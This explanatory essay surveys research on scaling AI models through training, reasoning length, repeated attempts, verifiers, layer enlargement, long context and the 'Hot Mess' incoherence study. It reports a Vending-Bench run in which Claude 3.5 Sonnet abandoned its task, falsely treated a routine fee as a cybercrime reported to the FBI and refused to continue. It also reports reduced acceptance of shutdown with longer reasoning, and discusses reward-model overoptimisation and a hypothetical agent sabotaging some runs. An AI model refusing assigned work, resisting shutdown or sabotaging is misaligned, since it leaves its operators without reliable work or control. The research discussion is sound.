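Scaling laws describe training runs that go to plan, but large runs sometimes become unstable. In a loss spike, the loss jumps suddenly partway through training, and a model that had been predicting text well starts predicting it badly. Many spikes fade within a few hundred steps. In other cases the run diverges, meaning the loss stays high and the model never recovers.

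A setting called the learning rate determines how far the training program moves the parameters after each batch of text. If a move overshoots, the network's outputs become badly wrong, which can make the next correction too large as well. The most widely used method, Adam, scales each move by the recent size of the corrections to that parameter, so a large correction after a run of small ones can move the parameter too far. Attention can also become unstable if its internal scores grow until each token draws almost entirely on one other token. A slight change may then make it draw on a different one instead.

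Larger models were more prone to unstable training because the highest safe learning rate tends to fall as a network grows. In *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (2023), Wortsman and colleagues reproduced some of the problems of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate. Large runs also often used 16-bit numbers to save memory and time, and some 16-bit formats can't hold very large values.

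Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM had about 20 spikes in its loss during training, at irregular intervals, while its smaller versions had none. In *PaLM* (2022), Chowdhery and colleagues report that they restarted training from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, after which the spike didn't return. When they trained an earlier copy of the model on the same batches, there was no spike. The spikes were therefore apparently caused by the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the network, rather than by bad text alone.

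Meta had more trouble with OPT-175B, a model of about the same size as GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues report in *OPT* (2022) that whenever the loss diverged, they restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of each correction. Hardware failures forced at least 35 more manual restarts over two months.

Developers have since learned to prevent most of these failures. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and reported that it had no irrecoverable spikes and never returned to an earlier copy. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025), which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. Attention scores had exceeded 1,000 in a smaller trial run, so the company added a rule that scales down the parameters that produce the scores whenever one exceeds 100.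 Other developers keep the scores in range by normalising the numbers used to compute them, or remove training text that contains long repeated sequences.

New designs can bring the problem back. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek researchers reported in *mHC* that a more elaborate way of connecting a network's layers had made a 27-billion-parameter run unstable because the connections amplified signals. They fixed this by restricting the connections to prevent the amplification. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a verifier scores its attempts, can also fail. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that an earlier method could make large models collapse irreversibly, and attributed this to noisy corrections that built up over long answers.

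A loss spike that doesn't fade is degradation, and such spikes were worst in the largest models, which gives some support to the idea that the AI would break down. But they happened during training, while engineers were watching and had saved earlier copies of the models. An AI that retrained itself without saving copies, or without checking its loss, would have no way to recover.

### Mistakes on easy questions

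A training run can go smoothly and still produce an unreliable model. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They compared the results with how difficult people found each question.

Larger models gave more correct answers overall, though the paper's title can be read to suggest otherwise. But they improved most on hard questions and still made some mistakes on easy ones, so the researchers found no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking. The newer models also declined to answer much less often. They tended to give plausible wrong answers to hard questions that an older model might have avoided, and people asked to check the answers often missed the errors.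 Rewording a question changed the answers less than before, although some questions remained sensitive to it.

Size was only one of the differences between these models. Developers had also trained the newer ones to follow instructions and please human raters, which may have taught them to answer when they should have declined. Figures that OpenAI published in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggest that this kind of training matters a great deal. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent.

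Errors on easy questions have become rarer too, and some recorded errors came from faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected questions in popular benchmarks that were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Leading models still failed some simple problems. On the original version of GSM8K, about 1,300 grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each appeared to make 45 mistakes. On the cleaned version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Claude had time to reason before answering, and Anthropic hasn't published its size, so the difference can't be attributed to training compute. An error count also doesn't measure incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts.

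## A trained model given more time to think

A trained model can use extra inference compute either to write longer reasoning before it answers or to make many separate attempts at a question and submit one of them.

Longer reasoning helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. Writing out its working lets it use the result of one step in the next and go back when two results conflict. Separate attempts help because the answers are partly random. A model that solves a problem one time in four has a 94 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, but something then has to pick the right answer.

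### What each doubling adds

Researchers usually plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling covers the same distance along the horizontal axis. If the points lie on a straight line, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. At 3 points per doubling, for example, a model would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much reasoning, to go from 60 to 90 per cent. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

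*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tested several reasoning models from 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was given budgets doubling in steps from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were run on their low, medium and high settings. Accuracy rose with the budget. But doubling the budget doesn't guarantee twice as much reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) found only a modest correlation between the budget requested and the amount the models wrote.

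Repeated attempts also bring diminishing returns. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the results of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. On average, the model's attempts were right 27 per cent of the time. If every problem had been equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer to 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Between one attempt and ten, each doubling of the number of attempts cut the share of unsolved problems by about a sixth on average.

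With many more attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reached 98 per cent. The share answered correctly by majority vote stayed near 43 per cent. The vote picks the most common answer, so it is little help on a problem that the model gets right one time in a hundred. Adding a second model would also be of limited help, because Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems.

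### Choosing among the attempts

To benefit from high coverage, a system needs a verifier that can recognise a right answer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar shows that its chance of submitting a right answer after *N* attempts is

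S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = tp and s = a + f(1 − p).

*a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong. For example, a model might be right 20 per cent of the time and have a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones.

| Attempts | At least one right answer | Right answer submitted |
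|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 69% |

With more attempts, the success rate levels off at *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. A better model or a better verifier can raise this ceiling. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100 per cent and extra attempts remain useful for much longer.

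Extra attempts never lower the success rate in this table, but they can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. Suppose each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. A verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The model submits the first accepted answer, gaining one point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. The average gain per problem is 0.21 with one attempt, peaks at 0.34 with four, falls to 0.05 with 32 and is negative with 100. The model soon solves the solvable problems, so later attempts mostly give it more chances to get a wrong answer accepted on the impossible ones.

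*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If an attempt is right with probability α and passes the verifier with probability ρ, and the verifier accepts a share ε of wrong answers, then the share of passing answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε/ρ.

Even a verifier that looks reliable can pass mostly wrong answers when the model rarely solves the problem. If a verifier accepts every right answer and only 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 1 per cent of the passing answers are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time, but 91 per cent are wrong on a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts. Human experts checked passing answers and confirmed that they were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts to get one.

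Adding more verifiers doesn't always solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling if it increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This happened on the maths problems but not on GPQA. Software tests also accepted a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model had written them, so improving the model can make its verifier less reliable.

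### When the highest score is the wrong choice

Many systems submit the answer with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. With this method, extra attempts can make the submitted answers worse even if no wrong answer carries a special penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers the large model would score higher, and used these to choose the best of *n* answers.

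They measured how far this selection moves the system from its ordinary answers by

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and found that the true score, counted from its starting level, followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the second is the harm from choosing answers that the reward model overrates. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, it peaks at about 150 attempts and returns to its starting level at about 24 million. The fall is slow because *d* grows very slowly with *n*, from 2.4 at 1,000 attempts to only 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data from up to 1,000 attempts and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

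Part of the explanation is that the highest-scoring answer, though often also good, often ranks first partly because of errors in its favor. But ordinary random errors would only make the true gains smaller than they looked. Gao and colleagues note that for the true score to fall, the errors must be of a different kind, or some other process must be at work. For example, a reward model might overrate an unusual type of answer that rarely appears in a small sample.

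Larger reward models trained on more comparisons reached higher true scores. Making the answering model larger didn't have the same effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score than one with 1.2 billion, but it gained less from selection and peaked at almost the same KL. An AI that used all its extra compute to generate answers would therefore still have the faults of its old verifier.

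Iyengar's analysis suggests when to expect a fall. As the number of attempts grows, this method's success rate approaches the share of the highest-scoring answers that are right, so more attempts keep helping if nearly all of those answers are right. Iyengar also tested a planning method that estimates a verifier's error rates from a small set of problems with known answers and uses them to decide how to divide the compute. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

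### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy even without a faulty verifier. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 on tasks designed to show this. In the simplest task, a prompt mentions an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 nearly always gave the right answer, two. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent, or to about 80 per cent when the distractions were pieces of Python code. The model often considered the simple answer partway through, then went back to the distractions.

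Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set of trials they told the model how much to reason. In the other they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. When the length was left to DeepSeek R1, its accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractions fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest. Its accuracy didn't fall when the researchers told it how much to reason. Comparing answers whose length the model set can't show that length caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more.

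Familiar wording also misled the models. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models often recognised the famous birthday problem and began a complicated calculation. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, probably because the distractions hid the resemblance to that problem.

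In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. The real grades depended mostly on hours of study, but with longer reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Adding a few examples of real students to the prompt largely fixed this. Results on logic puzzles were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget. When the models chose how long to reason, the longer answers were less accurate, and in many of them the model repeatedly doubted its own deductions.

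These failures were specific to certain tasks and models. On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Training can remove the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound and became much less accurate when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps as well as right answers, longer reasoning improved its accuracy up to a point. The best version reached 77.1 per cent accuracy with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

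Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3. Answers to most of their other safety questions changed little. The shutdown answers are about a hypothetical event, so they are weak evidence of what either model would do.

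### The "Hot Mess" study

Hägele and colleagues set out to measure whether consistent or erratic mistakes dominate as models reason for longer and grow larger.

The idea came from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the five researchers. Many warnings about superintelligence describe a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein argued that these warnings assume the machine will pursue any goal consistently, and proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less consistent, or more of a "hot mess". He tested this with a small survey. Four people listed a total of 60 non-human organisms, well-known humans, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent.

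A survey of eleven people's opinions can't establish much about machines, and the essay presented it as a pilot. The raters also disagreed widely about consistency. An ant can do so few things that it has few chances to look inconsistent, whereas a human can take up a hobby and then abandon it. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a response to the essay, calls it weak evidence against catastrophic risk and suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment. By that standard, humans are the most powerful animals on Earth despite being inconsistent.

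The 2026 study replaced opinions with measurements. For a question with a known answer, Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how far separate attempts differ from that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, both summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variance.

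Two models might each answer a five-option question correctly 20 per cent of the time. When wrong, one always picks the same option, while the other spreads its mistakes evenly over all four wrong options. The study includes a version of the split based on the Brier score. This score represents an answer as a list of five numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measures squared distances between lists.

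| | Same wrong option | Mistakes spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.2 on the right option, 0.8 on one wrong option | 0.2 on every option |
| Bias² | 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 | 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Total error | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Incoherence | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two models are equally accurate, but the second is much less consistent. The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a different version of the incoherence measure, based on logarithms of probabilities, which gives about 0.25 and 0.93 for the same two models. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both versions, so the direction of a change in incoherence is more informative than its exact value.

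The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that agents try to fix. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software problems, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. They also trained small networks on an artificial task.

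### Does longer reasoning make errors erratic?

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning each model used on average, then divided them into equal groups. For every model family, incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On the software problems, incoherence also rose with the number of actions the agent took. In one extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched its answer to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

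Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation, since models reason for longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong. Both random and consistent errors rose with the length of reasoning, but random errors, measured as variance, rose faster. This differs from what some readers expected when they called the result trivial, because they thought harder questions would increase only the random errors. The trend is therefore evidence about how models fail on hard questions, though it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes those failures.

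Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. They split each question's answers at the median length and found much higher incoherence in the longer half, though both halves were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as an explanation, but it leaves others. One critic pointed out that a short argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support almost any. The wider spread of answers would then come from the question. A model may also reason for longer on the attempts where it happens to start unsure. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

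A better test of the doubling question is to change how much a model reasons. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. The effect was much smaller than the increase in incoherence between naturally short and naturally long answers. An unusually long answer may therefore be a sign of incoherence, even though a larger budget seems to make most models slightly more consistent.

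### Larger models and averaged answers

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy.

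Incoherence can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose making a model larger cuts its bias² from 0.8 to 0.4 and its variance from 0.8 to 0.6. Its total error falls from 1.6 to 1.0 and it makes fewer erratic mistakes, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

The original announcement emphasized the settings where larger models were more incoherent. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objected that in most of the experiments incoherence fell or stayed the same as models got larger. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions. The objection seems right about the language models. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the link between reasoning length and incoherence as their most robust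 finding.

The decline on easy questions may also be due to mistakes in the answer keys, which the method assumes are correct. When a key is wrong, a model that answers the question correctly every time appears to make a perfectly consistent error. As models improve, these faulty questions account for more of their remaining errors on easy material, which would lower the measured incoherence.

The clearest result in favour of the hot-mess idea came from the artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn where to go before they learned to get there reliably. But each network always chose its most probable next token, so it would have followed the same path every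 time from a given starting point. The variance in this task is therefore across 4,096 starting points rather than across repeated attempts at one question.

Averaging reliably reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the five-option example, averaging four answers would cut the second model's variance from 0.8 to 0.2 and its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Its average answer would still favour no option, so the model would be more consistent but no better at identifying the right answer. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average away an irreversible action such as deleting a company's database.

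### What the measure leaves out

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English describes an agent that is confused and ineffective. Under the study's definition, a broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent, while a highly capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent. RobertM saw no reason to find such a model reassuring.

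One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", though the conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the original term. Sohl-Dickstein defended the substance, saying that a model whose errors were mostly variance would put people in "a much better position", and expects measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

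That defence works if variation between attempts means the model has no stable wrong goal, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If a model makes the same mistake every time it fails a question, its incoherence on that question equals its accuracy under the Brier version of the formula. An agent that did its job properly in 90% of runs and carried out the same sabotage in the other 10% would have an incoherence of 0.9. Its owners might find the pattern by comparing many runs, but a single sabotaged run could do the damage.

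A low score can mislead as well. RobertM distinguished bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a tendency to pursue something else. A model that consistently misunderstands a chemistry question has no hidden goal, and neither did KataGo when it misjudged rings of stones. A model that behaved well whenever it was tested would show no errors to divide into consistent and erratic ones. The study measures how the balance between those two kinds of error shifts on tasks with known answers, not how often goal-directed failure occurs, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that hidden goals are hard to study in this way. They also warn that poorly chosen training objectives would remain a problem for very capable models, because bias towards the wrong objective could persist after the other errors had disappeared.

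## A model given more memory

An AI that doubled its memory could enlarge its parameters, context window or stored notes, none of which grow when a model reasons for longer. The benefit would depend on which one it enlarged.

### Enlarging a trained network

New parameters that start at random values send noise through the rest of the network. This makes its answers worse, and the large corrections that follow in training can erase what it had learned. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) avoided this by enlarging networks in ways that leave their output unchanged at first.

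A simple neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes it on. Suppose a unit outputs 3 and a unit in the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 4 to get 12. To widen the layer, Chen and colleagues copy the first unit and halve the outgoing weight, so the two copies together still give 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12. To deepen the network, they insert a layer that passes on its input unchanged. They also add a little random noise so the copies can learn different things, because identical copies might keep receiving identical corrections during training.

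They tested widening on an image-recognition network that had only 30 per cent of the usual parameters in most of its layers. After being widened to the standard size and trained further, it became as accurate as a standard network trained from scratch, so starting small did no lasting harm. The further training took about 3 million batches of images, compared with about 5 million from scratch, though the 3 million excludes the small network's original training. Widening only gave the network room to improve, and the improvement came from the further training.

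In August 2018, OpenAI enlarged a much more ambitious system, OpenAI Five, which learned the five-against-five video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes doubling the system's main layer from 2,048 units to 4,096 about two months into training. The parameter count rose from about 44 million to 157 million, because doubling the units in a layer roughly quadruples the connections among them.

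This layer feeds its output back into itself at the next moment of the game, so the team couldn't isolate the new units from the old ones. They gave the new parameters small random values, choosing the largest scale that didn't noticeably lower the agent's skill rating. They also set the learning rate to zero for several hours so the running averages Adam uses to scale its updates could settle.

In April 2019 the enlarged agent beat the world champions, and it then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. Over ten months the team had made more than twenty such changes, which they called surgery, to the network and its game, and had tried many others that failed. They then trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the original compute, and the new agent beat the old one in more than 98 per cent of games.

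Berner and colleagues conclude that the old agent had levelled off at a lower standard. It had also been through changes to the game's rules and many experiments with training settings, so the enlargement may not be the cause. The comparison suggests that a system can keep working through repeated modification and become the best in the world, yet still be worse than one trained from scratch.

One of the failed changes shows how damage can spread. Players can pay to bring a dead hero back into the game, and a fixed script had made that decision for the agent. When the team let the agent decide, it chose badly at first, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player chose badly. Its overall skill dropped significantly. The team avoided this by slowly increasing the share of games in which the agent made the decision.

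### Copying the layers of a language model

Developers can enlarge a language model by copying some of its layers, each of which has its own attention and further calculations. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, did this with Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They removed the last 8 layers from one copy and the first 8 from another, then joined the two. The new model had 10.7 billion parameters and 48 layers, with the original layers 1 to 24 followed by layers 9 to 32. Joining two complete copies would have put layer 1 directly after layer 32, and they suspected that further training could not quickly repair this mismatch.

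The joined model was worse than Mistral 7B at first, but it recovered quickly when Kim and colleagues trained it further. Its final average score on six standard tests was 66.0, compared with 61.0 for Mistral. More than half of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, on which it scored 55.5 and Mistral scored 37.8. The gain on MMLU was much smaller, from 64.2 to 65.5.

The new layers can't account for all of SOLAR's improvement over Mistral, because SOLAR also had more training. A fairer test would give the original model extra training too, and *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes that comparison. It also describes LLaMA Pro, a method that adds copied layers that initially have no effect, then trains only those layers. This applies the idea behind Net2Net to language models and avoids the initial drop.

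*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports that some common open models lost little performance until researchers removed a large fraction of their layers, up to half. Training may have failed to make good use of the deeper layers, in which case adding more might achieve very little.

### Repeating layers without training

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), the engineer David Noel Ng claims to have improved Qwen2-72B, an open model with 80 layers, by repeating seven middle layers without further training. In mid-2024 the result took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Ng had chosen the layers using maths questions and a test of emotional intelligence, so the leaderboard was a reasonably independent check.

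The choice of layers mattered. *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026) reports that repeating one layer did nothing, repeating too many made the model worse, and repeating blocks of about seven worked. Ng, who posted it as dnhkng, thinks training forms circuits that are useful only when whole. The results are self-reported, and the circuit theory is a guess.

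Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from plain repetition in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. They tried every possible block of layers in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, running each block three times. The task was to identify which of two people or things a pronoun referred to, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The unmodified model scored 68.75 per cent. Every version with repeated layers did worse, and some scored close to chance.

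They then averaged the result of each repetition with the earlier ones, which keeps the numbers inside the network closer to their values in training. This raised Gemma's scores on most tests, but usually by less than one percentage point, and most gains were within the margin of error. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the small Gemma went from 25.0 to 26.4 per cent. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. Adding random noise of the same size instead of a repetition usually did not help, which suggests that the repeated layers computed something useful.

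The disagreement with Ng may come from the size of the change. Seven extra layers lengthen an 80-layer model by 9 per cent, while running even a four-layer block three times lengthens Gemma's 26 layers by 31 per cent. Models also differ in how they respond to repeated layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, with no averaging, raised its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro.

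That paper also suggests why middle layers are the best ones to repeat. They represent text in similar ways, so one middle layer can process another's output. The early and final layers use different representations, so an early layer that is fed a late layer's output receives numbers unlike any it received in training. The evidence is a correlation in a single model. *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (2026), which applies the same method to a model that identifies marine species, calls the reason for the improvement unclear.

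Repeating layers doesn't need more memory for parameters, because the program runs the same stored layers again. It takes more time, so it is a way to use more inference compute.

### Models built to repeat their layers

Developers can also train a model with its layers repeated, so that the layers process their own earlier output during training. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares several designs, including repeating the whole stack of layers, running each layer several times before moving to the next, and repeating only the middle layers. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating the middle layers also worked best in models that had gained layers during training. Of six four-layer blocks, the third and fourth were consistently among the best to repeat.

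In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its scores on reasoning tests improved as it ran more loops, until it was using as much compute as a conventional model with 50 billion parameters. Scores levelled off after fewer loops on a test that needed little reasoning than on GSM8K.

The number of loops used in training also limits how much a model gains from running more. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters to run their layers four times. These models could match conventional ones several times their size, but their accuracy generally rose only up to about four loops and declined beyond that. An AI couldn't keep improving such a model just by adding loops; it would have to train the model to use them.

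### Reading twice as much text

A longer context window lets a model see more text without changing its parameters. But the text may fit in the window and still be hard to use, because attention has to pick out the relevant part. For each token, attention gives every earlier token a share of the total, and the shares add up to one. Suppose the one relevant token gets 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one. Among *n* irrelevant tokens, its share is

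1,000 / (1,000 + *n*).

The share of attention that goes to relevant tokens is 50 per cent with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 33 per cent with 2,000 and 3 per cent with 32,000. A real model has many attention components and can learn to give relevant tokens more weight, so this calculation shows only why a longer text makes it harder to focus on them.

The simplest test of a long context is to hide a sentence in a long document and ask the model about it. Models can do well by finding words that appear in both the question and the sentence. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) removed that shortcut in *NoLiMa*. For example, a model might have to work out which character has been to Dresden from a hidden sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The question and the sentence share no words that would help the model find the answer, so it has to know that the opera house is in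 Dresden.

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models that could supposedly handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of that, 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. The models had the knowledge and reasoning ability to answer the question, since they could do so when the text was short. The researchers attribute the fall to attention, which is less able to locate the right sentence in a long text when that sentence shares no words with the question.

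Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), at the database company Chroma, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* and found that they became less reliable as their input grew longer, even on simple tasks. In one test, a model had to copy out one word repeated many times, with a single different word somewhere in the series. Models made more mistakes on longer series, but they also had to write longer answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reading more.

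In another experiment, models answered questions about a user's past conversations better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the whole history of about 113,000. Sentences that resembled the answer but were wrong also lowered accuracy. Surprisingly, models found hidden sentences more easily when the researchers shuffled the surrounding text than when it was in logical order. Length alone can't explain this difference, because shuffling doesn't change the length.

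Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these scores are out of date. The experiments still show that window size is a poor guide to how much text a model can use. Doubling the window helps if the second half contains something the task needs. If it contains only old messages and near misses, a program that selects the useful 300 tokens may help more.

### Running a vending machine

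An AI agent has to use its memory over thousands of steps, and much of what it reads is its own earlier messages. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending-machine business to run. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second agent restocks the machine and collects the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from prices, weather and the day of the week.

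Each run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's input included only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes of any length in three kinds of storage. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the job for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day context filled |
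|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Did not stop | Not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
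| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In that run, an email gave the date an order should arrive, and the agent tried to restock early that day, before the goods came. When this failed, it treated the business as broken and announced that it was closing. The $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, and the agent reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. From then on it refused to continue, at one point citing the laws of physics.

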